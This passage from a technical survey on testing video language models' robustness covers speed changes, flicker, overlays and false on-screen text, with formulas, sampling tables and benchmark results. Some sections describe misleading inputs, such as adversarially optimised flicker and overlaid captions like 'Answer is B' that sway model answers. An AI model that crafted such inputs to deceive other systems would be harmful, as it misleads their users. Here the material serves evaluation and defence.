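Their labels rely on the original movement being roughly steady. If a rolling ball is already slowing down, speeding up the second half of the clip might only cancel out the slowdown. To check, they measured how much the picture changed between neighbouring frames in each half of 300 clips. The measurement agreed with the label for 97.7% of the accelerating clips and 95.0% of the decelerating ones. A tester can easily run the same check and discard the clips that fail it.

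Models could also use the middle frame as a shortcut, because it shows the action about a quarter done in an accelerating clip and about three quarters done in a decelerating one. When Kim and colleagues replaced the whole video with repeated copies of its middle frame, two of their models fell to about 38% across their new test sets, so the models could infer little from that frame alone.

In a separate test, Kim and colleagues played a short central part of a clip and then the whole clip, or the reverse, so that the movement changed speed halfway. Guessing would score 33.3%. Open models scored between 19.4% and 51.9%, and the team's own models scored between 92.5% and 99.2%, probably in part because they had trained on questions with the same wording.

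All of these questions are about the speed change itself. No published test appears to measure whether a speed ramp changes a video LLM's answers to ordinary questions, such as what someone did and in what order, when coverage is controlled for.

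## Flickering colour and brightness

A failing lamp or a camera that keeps readjusting its exposure can make a video flicker. Flicker doesn't change the right answer to most questions, so a flicker test usually checks whether the model's answers stay the same. The main difficulty is making sure the flicker reaches the model, because a model that samples only a few frames may receive a steady tint or no change at all.

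### Describing a flicker exactly

A flicker adds the same offset to every pixel of a frame, and the offset changes over time:

x′(t, i, c) = clip[ x(t, i, c) + A(c) · w(f·t + φ) ]

Here x is the original value of pixel *i* at time *t* in colour channel *c* (red, green or blue). The amplitude A(c) is the largest shift in that channel's value, and *f* is the frequency in hertz (Hz), or cycles per second. The waveform *w* sets the shape of the cycle, such as a smooth sine wave or a square wave that jumps between −1 and 1, and φ is the starting point in the cycle. "Clip" keeps the result within the permitted range, usually 0 to 255.

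Equal amplitudes in all three channels make only the brightness flicker, while unequal amplitudes produce chromatic flicker. Clipping makes the effect uneven, because a white wall already at 255 can get darker but not brighter. A large amplitude can change the right answer, for instance by turning a white door pink, so human viewers need to check questions about colour or time of day.

If *f* is zero, the result is a constant tint. If each pixel gets its own random offset, the result is noise within the frame. A constant tint is a useful control for flicker. If it lowers a model's accuracy as much as a flicker of the same size does, the change over time isn't the cause. The tester should run this control at both extremes of the flicker cycle, because a dark frame may hide details that a bright one shows.

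Steady lighting changes are better studied than flicker. *Are Video Reasoning Models Ready to Go Outside?* (2026) simulates dusk, night, overexposure and shadow. In *GRAPE-Bench*, He, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested 23 open models on 12 kinds of damage, none of which was flicker. Qwen3.5-27B scored 85.8% on overexposed everyday videos and 82.1% on underexposed ones. All 23 models did worse on the underexposed set, by 2.4 to 8.7 points, but the two sets contain different questions, so darkness may not be the cause.

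### Other meanings of "flicker"

Benchmarks use the word for several other things, so a tester has to check the definition before comparing results.

- *VDFP* (2026), a method for repairing videos, removes banding, in which stripes of brightness cross the picture. A single frame can show the stripes, whereas a single frame with a uniform offset looks like an ordinary tinted picture.
- Jia and colleagues told the model that checked their video-quality descriptions that "flicker" meant camera shake only. *VQA²* (2024), a model for judging video quality, answered a question about camera shake by reporting "a slight flicker".
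- *VBench* (2023), a benchmark for generated video, measures the average difference D between neighbouring frames and scores a clip as (255 − D)/255. On an otherwise still clip, a brightness offset that alternates between +10 and −10 gives a score of 0.92. Movement also changes pixels, so the benchmark measures flicker on scenes meant to be static.

A model's predictions can also flicker, changing between frames that look alike. In *Do Image Classifiers Generalize Across Time?*, Shankar, Dave and colleagues (2021) took one frame from each of 3,139 videos, along with up to ten frames (about 0.3 seconds) on either side. Reviewers removed any that looked different from the chosen frame. A classifier counted as correct only if it was right on every remaining frame, and the median accuracy drop was 16 points on one dataset and 10 on the other. Part of this drop comes from the rule itself, because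 a classifier that is right on 99% of frames, with independent errors, would be right on all 21 frames only 81% of the time.

Those videos contain no flicker, but the idea gives testers a useful baseline. They can shift every sampled frame of a clean clip by a frame or two and ask the question again. If the shift changes 4% of a video LLM's answers, a flicker that changes 5% has had very little effect.

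### What sampling leaves of a flicker

If the software takes *r* frames a second, the flicker advances by f/r cycles between one sampled frame and the next. Complete cycles make no difference, so only the fraction left over matters:

g = f/r − (f/r rounded down to a whole number)

A 10 Hz colour cycle sampled once a second completes exactly ten cycles between frames, so *g* is zero. Every sampled frame has the same phase, and the model receives a constant tint. If the waveform is a sine that starts at zero and the samples fall on whole seconds, the colour offset is always zero and the model receives the clean clip. At 10.25 Hz, *g* is 0.25 and the tint repeats every four frames, as it would at 0.25 Hz. This effect, called aliasing, also makes wheels in films appear to stand still.

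The table gives *g* for several samplers. Zero means a constant tint and 0.5 means that two tints alternate.

| Flicker | 1 frame a second | 2 a second | 5 a second | 8 a second | 16 frames from 60 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 Hz | 0.25 | 0.13 | 0.05 | 0.03 | 0.94 |
| 10 Hz | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| 10.25 Hz | 0.25 | 0.13 | 0.05 | 0.28 | 0.44 |
| 10.5 Hz | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.1 | 0.31 | 0.38 |

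These values assume that the software samples at exact times. In practice, it rounds to whole frames of the file. A 30-frame-a-second file has only three frames per cycle at 10 Hz, so the tester should calculate the offsets from the numbers of the frames the software sampled.

The same 10 Hz file therefore has a constant tint for one model and an alternating tint for another. This problem can also affect comparisons between sampling rates. *Moment-Video* (2026), a benchmark of brief events, tested four models at 1, 5, 8 and 16 frames a second. A 10 Hz flicker added to that test would look constant at 1 and 5 frames a second but would vary at 8 and 16.

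This frequency is realistic. On a 50 Hz electricity supply, many lamps dim 100 times a second, and a camera recording at 30 frames a second with a short exposure captures this as a 10 Hz flicker.

For regular waveforms like these, every frequency above half the sampling rate produces the same sampled frames as some frequency below it, so at one frame a second the only distinct tests are between 0 and 0.5 Hz. Frequencies between an eighth and a quarter of the sampling rate are a good choice if the clip lasts several cycles. Whole multiples of the sampling rate give every frame the same tint. At exactly half the rate, a sine wave can be zero at every sample, so a square wave is safer. The tester can also draw a new random offset for each frame, which changes the tint at any sampling rate but no longer tests a particular frequency.

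Dense sampling can capture fast flicker, but the model may still not use it. *Time Blindness* (2025) tested people and models on clips whose content viewers can recognise only from changes over time. People identified 95.6% of the clips at 30 frames a second, 59.4% at ten and none at one. GPT-4o and three Qwen models, all since superseded, scored 0% at every rate.

### Why merging frames can cancel a flicker

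Some encoders, including those of the Qwen-VL models, take frames in pairs and respond almost entirely to the average of the two. If one frame has an offset of +20 and the other −20, the average has none. For a sine wave, the amplitude left after averaging is

A · |cos(πg)|

With *g* at 0.5, none of the amplitude remains. At 0.25, 71% remains, and at 0.125, 92%. A little of an alternating tint may still get through because of clipping and the encoder's weak response to the difference between the two frames. The formula follows from the encoder's design, but no published flicker test appears to have checked it.

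A model with this kind of encoder could therefore look more robust than InternVL3.5, which encodes each frame separately, only because averaging had removed the flicker. Using the same tint for both sampled frames in each pair avoids this problem.

### LongVQUBench: asking models about flicker in long videos

Very few published tests isolate flicker. *Measuring Robustness and Efficiency in a Connectome-Constrained Fly Visual System Model* (2026) includes it among six kinds of damage, but tests networks that detect approaching objects, not video LLMs. *LongVQUBench* (Nema, Zhu and colleagues, July 2026) includes it in a test of whether models can judge the quality of long videos.

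The benchmark has 1,200 videos, which average 742 seconds, and 1,500 questions. For 888 of the videos, the researchers cut good footage into 15-second clips, damaged some of these and joined the clips again. They used 14 kinds of damage to single frames and four kinds that develop over time:

| Damage | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flicker | 0.2 (mild flashes) | 0.7 (strong flicker) | 1.2 (like a strobe) |
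| Frame drop | 0.1 (barely noticeable) | 0.4 (choppy) | 0.7 (like a slideshow) |
| Jitter | 5 (slight shake) | 15 (clearly unstable) | 30 (strong shaking) |
| Stutter | 5 (short freezes) | 15 (noticeable pauses) | 25 (long freezes) |

The levels have no units, and the description of flicker gives no frequency or waveform. It also defines flicker as bright and dark bands but describes the levels as flashes, so it is unclear whether the whole frame changes. Another tester couldn't reproduce the edit from this description. If the stutter values count frames, even the longest freeze lasts less than a second in a 30-frame-per-second video, so sampling one frame per second would never capture the frozen frame twice.

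The questions cover a single damaged stretch, several stretches, or the whole video. Nema and colleagues tested three closed models, seven open models and four agents, which choose their own frames. The table shows ten of these 14. The middle columns cover questions about whether a single stretch is damaged, and when, how and how badly. The last column covers all the multiple-choice questions.

| Model | Frames | Whether | When | How | How badly | Overall |
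|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 256 | 84.6% | 71.5% | 56.5% | 49.0% | 69.5% |
| Gemini 3 | 128 | 76.5% | 68.0% | 54.0% | 48.0% | 66.8% |
| DeepVideoDiscovery | Own choice | 77.3% | 83.3% | 56.3% | 59.7% | 66.0% |
| Qwen-VL-Max | 64 | 70.0% | 65.5% | 51.0% | 44.0% | 64.0% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 64 | 46.5% | 62.5% | 47.0% | 46.2% | 60.3% |
| Long-RL | 64 | 73.3% | 74.3% | 48.3% | 51.7% | 59.9% |
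| LLaVA-Video | 8 | 30.5% | 57.0% | 43.0% | 36.0% | 54.5% |
| VQA² | 8 | 62.5% | 53.6% | 48.0% | 41.5% | 54.2% |
| VideoAgent | Own choice | 25.0% | 30.5% | 30.5% | 28.5% | 35.2% |
| ShareGPT4Video | 16 | 26.5% | 34.6% | 28.0% | 32.6% | 29.1% |

The other four models scored between 35.6% and 56.4% overall. The results combine all 18 kinds of damage, so none of these figures is for flicker alone.

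They may not measure perception of the damage very well either. Eight frames from a video of average length are 93 seconds apart, so a 15-second damaged stretch has a 16% chance of containing one. Yet on the validation questions about a single stretch, GPT-5 scored 72.4% with eight frames and 75.2% with 256. With eight frames, GPT-5 must have gotten most of its right answers from something other than the damaged footage, perhaps the wording of the options.

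Missing frames could also explain some of the low scores in the "whether" column. If those questions offer only "yes" and "no", guessing would give 50%, and a model that received no damaged frame would reasonably answer "no".

Nema and colleagues also loaded the videos at 1, 8 and 16 frames a second, which changed GPT-5's scores by less than a point. But the software then capped each video at the same number of frames, so this did not test dense sampling.

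### How small a change do models notice?

A model can keep its answer during a flicker either because it is robust or because the change is too small for it to detect. Chen, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *Just Noticeable Difference for Large Multimodal Models*, looked for the smallest change in a still picture that each of 20 models could detect. They showed each model an original and an altered copy, increased the alteration over 50 levels, and asked whether there was a noticeable difference. A level counted only if the model also reported a difference at the next two levels.

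| Viewer | Blur | Brightness | Colour saturation |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 1.24 | 8.91 | 4.18 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 1.27 | 19.66 | 8.93 |
| GPT-4o | 1.25 | 20.26 | 9.69 |
| InternVL2.5-38B | 1.87 | 19.82 | 13.53 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 2.79 | 32.00 | 22.16 |

If the levels are evenly spaced, people noticed darkening once it reached about 15%, while GPT-4o needed about 35%. For saturation, people needed an increase of about 30% and GPT-4o about 70%. The best models matched people on blur, although even the weakest blur was visible to nearly everyone.

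The comparison favours people, who apparently watched for a flicker between the two versions, while the models received two separate pictures. Flicker makes a small change much easier to notice. The test also includes no pairs of identical pictures, so a model that always reported a difference would get the best possible score.

*Contrast Sensitivity in Multimodal Large Language Models* (Hernández-Cámara, Gomez-Villa and colleagues, 2025) asked eight open models whether they could see a faint pattern in an image. None matched human vision in both overall sensitivity and how sensitivity varied between fine and coarse patterns. Most were less sensitive than people to coarse patterns, which are the test's closest equivalent to a change across a whole frame. The results also depended on how the question was worded.

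Gemini 2.5 Pro seems able to detect large colour changes, since it scored close to humans on REVEAL's spatial anomalies, which include colour shifts. A tester can measure the smallest colour flicker a model can detect by showing it pairs of neighbouring sampled frames, with some identical pairs mixed in, and asking whether the colours differ. If adding flicker to a video doesn't change the model's answer about it, that is good evidence of robustness only when the flicker's amplitude is above this threshold.

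### Flicker designed to mislead a model

Pony, Naeh and Mannor (2020) showed in *Over-the-Air Adversarial Flickering Attacks against Video Recognition Networks* that flicker optimised against an action classifier can make it misclassify actions, sometimes without viewers noticing the flicker. This is a worst case, because someone has searched for the pattern that causes the most errors. Flicker from an ordinary lamp isn't optimised this way, so its effect could be far smaller. A model that is robust to ordinary flicker may still be vulnerable to an attack, so the two kinds of flicker need separate scores. Results for these older classifiers may not apply to video LLMs.

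### Showing flickering clips to people

Flashing pictures can trigger seizures in people with photosensitive epilepsy, some of whom don't know they have it. Web accessibility guidelines generally allow no more than three flashes in any one second, and saturated red is especially risky. A strong 10 Hz flicker is well over that limit. *BurstDeflicker* (2025), a dataset for removing flicker, cites an IEEE standard on the health risks of flickering LEDs, but that standard covers lamps, not video clips.

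Testers should warn viewers beforehand, exclude anyone with a history of seizures or sensitivity to flashing light, turn off autoplay and let viewers stop at any time. A small, dim picture in a well-lit room reduces the risk but doesn't remove it.

Viewers can often check whether a question still has the same answer without watching the fast version, by looking at the sampled frames as separate stills. If the model samples once a second, they can also watch a 0.25 Hz cycle instead of a 10.25 Hz one, because both give the model the same tints.

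## Adding picture-in-picture and other overlays

An overlay, such as a caption, a logo or a second video in a corner, doesn't change the order or speed of the main video, so a model should still answer questions about that video correctly unless the overlay hides the evidence. But a viewer describing the whole screen should mention the overlay, so a test has to specify which part of the picture each question is about.

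### Describing an overlay exactly

If *x* is a pixel of the main video and *z* is the overlay's pixel at the same place, the new pixel is

x′ = (1 − α)x + αz

The opacity α ranges from 0 to 1. At 1, the overlay hides everything behind it, and at 0.5, both pictures show through. The other choices are easy to leave out of a description, but each can change the result.

| Choice | What to record | What it affects |
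|---|---|---|
| Size | Width and height as a share of the frame | How much it hides, and how much detail it keeps |
| Position | Coordinates, and any moment when it covers the evidence | Whether the question still has an answer |
| Duration | Start, end and number of sampled frames that contain it | Whether it reaches the model |
| Movement | A still picture, a playing video, or an overlay that travels across the frame | How much it stands out, and what a question about it can ask |
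| Content | Unrelated to the question, related to it, or in conflict with the right answer | Whether it distracts or misleads |
| Text | Exact wording, and letter height after resizing | Whether the model can read it |

When frames are sampled every 3.75 seconds, an inset that stays on screen for ten seconds appears in two or three of them. These frames are enough to answer a question about what the inset shows, but probably too few to answer one about a quick gesture inside it.

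The effect of an inset also depends on the encoder. If the encoder effectively averages frames in pairs, an opaque inset that appears in only one frame of a pair is encoded at roughly half opacity. When LLaVA-OneVision-2 reads the compressed stream, it favours the busiest patches, so a busy inset could take tokens from a quiet main picture, while a still inset would get few tokens outside the full images. Both effects are inferred from the models' designs rather than from tests.

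### How much of the input an inset occupies

A model that cuts 448 × 448 pixel frames into 14 × 14 pixel patches gets 32 × 32 = 1,024 patches per frame. An inset one fifth as wide and one fifth as high as the frame covers 1/25 of its area, or about 41 patches. If the model then merges each two-by-two block of patches into one token, the frame becomes 256 tokens and the inset accounts for about 10 of them.

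| Inset's width and height, as a share of the frame's | Width in pixels | Share of the area | Patches, of 1,024 | Tokens, of 256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/10 | 45 | 1% | 10 | 2.6 |
| 1/5 | 90 | 4% | 41 | 10 |
| 1/4 | 112 | 6.3% | 64 | 16 |
| 1/3 | 149 | 11.1% | 114 | 28 |
| 1/2 | 224 | 25% | 256 | 64 |

These figures are only equivalents in area, because the inset's edges rarely line up with the token grid. Each token covers 28 by 28 pixels, so the 90-pixel inset touches between 16 and 25 tokens, depending on its position. Only four to nine of those lie entirely within the inset, and the rest also cover part of the main picture.

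An inset this small hides only 4% of the frame. If accuracy drops sharply, the tester should first check whether the inset covered the evidence, then look for other causes. The inset is only 90 pixels across, which may be enough to recognise a face but not to read a street sign. To check whether the model can make out the inset, the tester can place it at the same size on a plain background and ask the model what it shows. If the model still can't tell, its failure on the full clip is due to low resolution rather than distraction.

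Text needs the same check. When a frame 1,080 pixels high is resized to a height of 448, letters 54 pixels high shrink to about 22 pixels, and letters 20 pixels high shrink to about eight. If a false caption doesn't change a model's answer, the text may have been too small for the model to read.

### Three effects and a control for each

An overlay can lower accuracy by hiding part of the main picture, drawing the model's attention away from it, or supplying false evidence. A test can separate these effects by comparing accuracy on four versions of the clip: one with no overlay, one with a plain box, one with an unrelated inset, and one with an inset that suggests a wrong answer. The box and both insets need to have the same size, position and timing.

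| Version | Hides part of the picture | Adds competing content | Suggests a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Re-encoded clean clip | No | No | No |
| Plain box | Yes | No | No |
| Unrelated inset | Yes | Yes | No |
| Inset with a wrong answer | Yes | Yes | Yes |

If a model scores 80%, 78%, 73% and 55% on these versions, hiding part of the frame lowers its score by two percentage points, competing content by another five, and false evidence by a further 18. Testing only the first and last versions would show the 25-point drop but not how much each effect contributed.

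How well the effects of the box, the unrelated inset and the misleading inset can be separated depends on their content. A bright box on a dark scene may itself draw attention, so it's worth testing the box in two colours. The unrelated inset must not match any of the answer options. If the question is which animal crosses the road and "dog" is an option, an inset of a dog is false evidence. The misleading inset should resemble the unrelated one in brightness and amount of movement, or it may do more harm simply because it is more noticeable.

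The wrong answers also help distinguish random errors from answers based on the inset. With four options, a model that switches to another answer at random will choose the option that matches the inset a third of the time. If nearly all its new answers match the inset, it is basing them on the inset. The baseline is how often the model chooses that same option when the inset is unrelated, because it may already have favoured that option.

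Some layouts put the two pictures side by side, which doesn't cover any of the main picture but makes it smaller once the software resizes the frame. The control for these layouts is the same arrangement with a blank second panel. Human viewers still have to check the misleading version, since INFACT's audit found that misleading captions left some questions without a clear answer.

### What studies of still images have separated

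Several studies have separated these effects, though with still images. *Same Answer, Different Representations* (Wani, Suglia and colleagues, 2026) has the cleanest comparison. It places boxes of identical size and position on pictures from SEEDBench, a multiple-choice benchmark. Some boxes were empty, some contained random characters, and others named an option, as in "Answer is B". The percentages below are the share of trials in which the model's answer changed.

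| Model | Empty box | Random text | Answer text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-2B | 4.3% | 6.4% | 19.2% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 8.4% | 12.4% | 20.3% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 14.8% | 19.8% | 31.6% |

For Qwen3-VL-2B, the text's meaning accounts for 12.8 of the 19.2 points, and the box alone for 4.3. The split is less clear-cut for the Gemma models. An empty box changed 14.8% of the larger one's answers, while replacing random characters with an answer added only 11.8 points. Testers would misread both Gemma models if they assumed that text does harm only through its meaning.

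Larger models were no steadier. Answer text changed 27.0% of the answers of Qwen3-VL-4B and 19.6% of those of the 8B version.

These figures count every change of answer, including changes from wrong to right, so subtracting them from 100% doesn't give the resist rate. The overlays named only options that the model had not chosen. When Qwen3-VL-2B had been right without an overlay, the answer text made it wrong 10.7% of the time, which is a resist rate of 89.3%. When it had been wrong, it changed its answer more often, in about a third of trials.

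Wani and colleagues also measured how much the overlays changed the direction of the model's internal representation of its input, using a similarity score where 1 means no change. For Qwen3-VL-2B, answer text reduced the similarity to 0.866, compared with 0.963 for rotating the picture by 30 degrees. In Gemma-3-4B, answer text moved the representation slightly less than rotation did. They treat a shift in the representation as hidden instability when the answer stays the same. But a model that reads a caption should represent it internally, so a large change isn't a fault in itself.

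#### Competition without hiding

Extra pictures supplied separately, rather than as overlays, can't hide any of the original picture. In *Back to the Question*, Huynh, Cohen and colleagues (2026) asked three open models questions about one picture while also giving them up to five others. They excluded any extra pictures that could support an answer. Accuracy fell by an average of 3.7 points with one extra picture and 13.3 points with five. Solid black pictures of the same size lowered accuracy by only 0.9 and 3.2 points, so most of the loss came from the content of the extra pictures rather than from the longer input.

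Qwen2.5-VL-7B lost 13.1 points when given five extra pictures, and naming the right picture in the prompt recovered only 2.3 of those points. To find the cause, Huynh and colleagues blocked particular connections inside this model. Blocking the flow of information from the extra pictures to the text tokens in layers 9 to 17 corrected 47% of the errors those pictures had caused, but made 5% of the right answers wrong. Blocking the exchange between pictures in the same layers corrected only 10% of the errors and made 57% of the right answers wrong. Much of the harm seems to occur when unrelated content enters the model's representation of the question.

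An inset may behave differently, because it shares a frame with the main picture and the vision encoder processes both together. Still, the result is a good reason not to assume that telling a model to "look only at the main picture" will make it ignore the inset.

Such instructions had uneven effects in an older study. In *On the robustness of multimodal language model towards distractions*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) placed unrelated pictures beside the originals in 2,000 illustrated school science questions. For 100 of these, they also used an image generator to paint an object, such as a pet, into a blank area of the original picture. Models from the generation of GPT-4o and Qwen2-VL lost between 0.3 and 4.6 points. With an instruction to ignore distractions, Qwen2-VL-2B rose from 63.3% to 65.6%, but CogVLM2, another open model, fell from 87.5% to 85.2%.

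Qwen2-VL-2B's new score is also higher than the 63.8% it got on the original pictures with the ordinary prompt, so the instruction probably helped it in a way unrelated to the added picture. Running the same instruction on the original pictures would show how much of the gain comes from reduced distraction. The small losses are hard to generalize to insets, because the side-by-side layout hid none of the original picture and some of the models had the science questions in their training data.

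#### Related, unrelated and conflicting content

Unrelated content can do more harm than related content. Bae, Ok and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Effects of Distractors on Reasoning Vision-Language Models*, added objects to photographs and asked models to classify the main subject. A bird cage did little or no harm when the subject was a bird, while objects that suggested a different class lowered accuracy the most. In geometry problems, however, adding an unrelated table of data lowered accuracy the most. Accuracy also fell further with more or larger distractors, although in the geometry problems the first distractor caused most of the drop.

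The researchers used an image generator to blend the objects into the photographs, because model outputs sometimes mentioned crude pasting instead of describing the scene. In a picture-in-picture test, a visible border is normal and is a problem only if the plain box and the two insets have different borders.

The questions in an inset test also have to be hard enough for a distraction to matter, or any model would look robust. In *MoGround* (2026), a benchmark that pairs pictures with text, irrelevant captions made models miss 3.4% to 13.6% of the picture questions they otherwise answered correctly, depending on the model. Irrelevant pictures had almost no effect on questions about text. *MoGround* attributes this to the questions being too easy, since every model answered more than 99% of them correctly.

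### False text on video: "When Text Hijacks Vision"

*When Text Hijacks Vision* (Qi, Cui and colleagues, first released in April 2026) presents a benchmark for false text overlays on video. Its 6,057 samples use videos from the existing datasets LLaVA-Video, VideoMME and TemporalBench. In one video, a person ties up a horse and then opens a black case, while the text on screen says that the person cleans the stable. The model must choose what the person does next from four options, including cleaning the stable.

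Each sample has false text, true text or no text. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote the false text, and people checked the annotations. Any text appears on every frame, so sampling can't miss it, and it is positioned to avoid the part of the picture that holds the answer. The researchers varied the text's colour and position and rated each contradiction from 1 (a peripheral detail) to 5 (the direct opposite of the right answer).

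The paper refers to six models, but its main results cover five, plus versions of Qwen3-VL-8B with different prompts or training. Each cell below gives the share of answers that were correct when false text was on screen, followed by the share that matched the false text.

| Model | LLaVA-Video | VideoMME | TemporalBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 72.8% / 7.4% | 60.1% / 13.5% | 61.9% / 38.0% |
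| Qwen3-VL-235B | 50.2% / 60.1% | 42.6% / 55.6% | 26.7% / 73.2% |
| InternVL3.5-241B | 49.7% / 62.5% | 38.4% / 57.3% | 25.9% / 76.7% |
| Qwen3-VL-30B | 27.6% / 71.4% | 34.7% / 58.7% | 15.7% / 80.1% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 27.8% / 71.1% | 28.4% / 61.7% | 12.1% / 87.9% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, reasoning step by step | 29.5% / 68.6% | 29.0% / 56.0% | 12.6% / 87.4% |

When Qwen3-VL-8B answered incorrectly on LLaVA-Video and TemporalBench, it nearly always chose the answer that matched the overlaid text. If the overlay had only hidden part of the video or confused the model, the errors would have been spread over the other wrong options too. By far the best explanation is that the model treated the false text as evidence, even without an empty box or unrelated text as controls. On TemporalBench, the model scored below the 25% expected from guessing.

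The largest of the Qwen models did best, but it still followed the text more than half the time on all three datasets. Reasoning step by step raised Qwen3-VL-8B's accuracy by less than two points. Gemini 3.1 Pro was far more resistant, though it still gave the text's answer 38% of the time on TemporalBench.

Some of the published numbers can't be right. The percentages of correct answers and of answers matching the false text add up to more than 100% for Qwen3-VL-235B on LLaVA-Video and for InternVL3.5-241B on LLaVA-Video and TemporalBench, though no answer can be both. The paper's main results also conflict with an appendix on how much false text lowers accuracy on VideoMME. The main results give drops of 0.7 points for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 19.3 for Qwen3-VL-8B, while the appendix gives 15.3 and 35.6. Gemini ranks above the open models in both, but the exact size of the gap is uncertain.

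#### Following the text in both directions

The paper's summary measures also let readers calculate accuracy with no text and with true text. The results below are rounded to whole percentages and listed in the order no text, true text, false text. The last row gives results for the remedy Qi and colleagues propose.

| Model | LLaVA-Video | VideoMME | TemporalBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 74 / 73 / 73 | 61 / 63 / 60 | 77 / 87 / 62 |
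| Qwen3-VL-8B | 87 / 99 / 28 | 48 / 94 / 28 | 62 / 94 / 12 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B with the remedy | 73 / 79 / 77 | 47 / 57 / 43 | 53 / 57 / 53 |

Qwen3-VL-8B answered almost everything correctly when the text was true and did very badly when it was false, so it seems to have followed the text in both cases. False text lowered its accuracy on TemporalBench from 62% to 12%. If the runs with and without false text covered the same questions, at most a fifth of its originally correct answers stayed correct.

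On the first two datasets, Gemini's accuracy hardly depended on the text, which made it robust to false text but meant that true text barely helped. On TemporalBench, true text raised its accuracy by 10 points and false text lowered it by 15.

Gemini's errors were less likely to match the text when it flatly contradicted the video than when the conflict was mild. For the open models, stronger contradictions made such errors more likely. The paper finds that false claims about time misled the models most and false claims about actions misled them least. It suggests that models rely on the text for claims about time because checking them takes evidence from many frames.

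#### What the remedy does

The remedy processes each frame with two frozen Qwen3-VL-8B encoders, one of them specialised in reading text. It then compares their descriptions of each patch. Partway through the language model, four added modules handle conflicts about time, actions, objects and space, and a router chooses one of them for each token with the scores

g = Gate(h) + ½(1 − c) · softmax(Cls(h))

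*h* is the token's internal state, and *c* is the similarity between the two descriptions, from −1 to 1. "Gate" is the ordinary learned choice of module, and "Cls" is a classifier that predicts the type of conflict. When the descriptions agree completely, *c* is 1 and the second term is zero. The more they disagree, the more the classifier influences the choice.

With false text on screen, the method raised accuracy from 28% to 77% on LLaVA-Video and from 12% to 53% on TemporalBench, but by only 14 points on VideoMME. The training samples came from LLaVA-Video, which may explain why the method worked best there.

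The paper reports that the remedy preserves ordinary ability, but its own results imply some loss. Without any text, accuracy was about 15 points lower than the original model's on LLaVA-Video and nine points lower on TemporalBench. With true text, it fell from 94% to 57% on both VideoMME and TemporalBench. The trained model appears to have learned more to discount on-screen text in general than to judge whether it matches the video. Testing only with false text would not have revealed this.

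### Asking about the main picture, the inset and their relation

Many overlays carry useful content. Broadcasters put a sign-language interpreter in a corner of the screen, and reaction videos use an inset to show someone watching the main clip. Systems that search for copied videos may have to recognise a clip inset in another video and ignore the surrounding video.

If a test asks only about the main picture, a model that never processes the inset gets a perfect resist rate. A video LLM's summary can also leave out what a small inset shows, so it's better to ask about the inset directly. One example is a reaction video in which a skateboarder falls and the viewer in the inset starts to laugh eight seconds later.

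| Question | Right answer | Would a model that ignores the inset get it right? |
|---|---|---|
| What happens to the skateboarder in the main picture? | Falls | Yes |
| What does the person in the inset do? | Laughs | Only by guessing |
| Does the person in the inset laugh before or after the fall? | After | Only by guessing |
| How many people are on screen, counting the inset? | Two | No |
| Which picture shows the skateboard, the main one or the inset? | The main one | Probably |

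The question has to specify which part of the screen it refers to. "What is the person doing?" has two defensible answers here, so marking "laughing" wrong would penalise the model for an ambiguous question. Questions about false captions need the same precision, because "What does the caption say the person does?" and "What does the person do?" have different right answers. A model that gets both right has read the caption without treating it as evidence of what the person does.

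Questions about whether an event in the inset comes before or after one in the main video are the hardest to write, because a model can often guess the answer from common sense. For example, people usually laugh after a fall. If the laugh in the inset comes eight seconds after the fall in the main video, the tester can shift the inset 16 seconds earlier, so that the laugh comes eight seconds before the fall. A model that answers "after" for both versions is relying on what usually happens. If frames are sampled every 3.75 seconds, the laugh must last at least that long to be sure of appearing in one.

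Another check is to swap the two pictures. The reaction becomes the main picture and the skateboarder moves to the corner, so the right answers to "What happens in the main picture?" and "What happens in the inset?" also swap. A model that always describes the skateboarder, because he moves more, will get one of the two versions wrong. The swap works best with an inset a third or half as wide as the frame, because the skateboarder has to be recognisable at the smaller size.

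## Scoring the results and judging whether they mean anything

In a perturbation test, the model answers every question twice, once for the clean video and once for the edited copy. A tester can compare the model's accuracy on the two versions or its answers question by question. These comparisons can lead to different conclusions, and neither means much without an estimate of how far the result could vary by chance.

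### Measures based on accuracy

Early benchmarks for action classifiers compared accuracies. Schiappa, Biyani and colleagues (2023), in *A Large-scale Robustness Analysis of Video Action Recognition Models*, defined two measures, with accuracy in per cent:

Absolute robustness = 1 − (clean accuracy − edited accuracy) / 100

Relative robustness = 1 − (clean accuracy − edited accuracy) / clean accuracy

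If one model's accuracy falls from 80% on clean clips to 60% on edited clips, and another's falls from 40% to 20%, both have an absolute robustness of 0.80. Relative robustness, which equals edited accuracy divided by clean accuracy, is 0.75 for the first model and 0.50 for the second, which lost half of its accuracy. Both measures exceed 1 if a model does better on the edited clips.

Yi, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *Benchmarking the Robustness of Spatial-Temporal Models Against Corruptions*, averaged accuracy over 12 kinds of damage, each at five severities. If A(c, s) is the accuracy under damage *c* at severity *s*, then

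PC(c) = [A(c, 1) + A(c, 2) + … + A(c, 5)] / 5

mPC = [PC(1) + PC(2) + … + PC(12)] / 12

rPC = mPC / clean accuracy

Here mPC is the mean performance under corruption, and rPC is the same thing as relative robustness, averaged over all 60 conditions.

A relative score can make a model look good even if it does badly on clean video. Yi and colleagues trained one copy of a classifier on foggy clips. It scored 41.6% on clean clips and averaged 41.8% on damaged ones, so its rPC was 100.5%. The copy trained on clean clips scored 78.9% on clean clips and averaged 65.8% on damaged ones, for an rPC of 83.4%. The fog-trained copy had the better relative score but was far less accurate on both kinds of clip, so a relative score should always appear beside the clean accuracy.

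### One example through every measure

Suppose a model correctly answers 280 of 400 four-option questions on clean video. After an edit that doesn't change the correct answers, it still gets 240 of those 280 right, along with 16 it had missed.

| | Right after the edit | Wrong after the edit | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right on clean video | 240 | 40 | 280 |
| Wrong on clean video | 16 | 104 | 120 |
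| Total | 256 | 144 | 400 |

All the usual measures come from these counts.

| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy | 280/400 | 70% |
| Edited accuracy, and mPC for this one condition | 256/400 | 64% |
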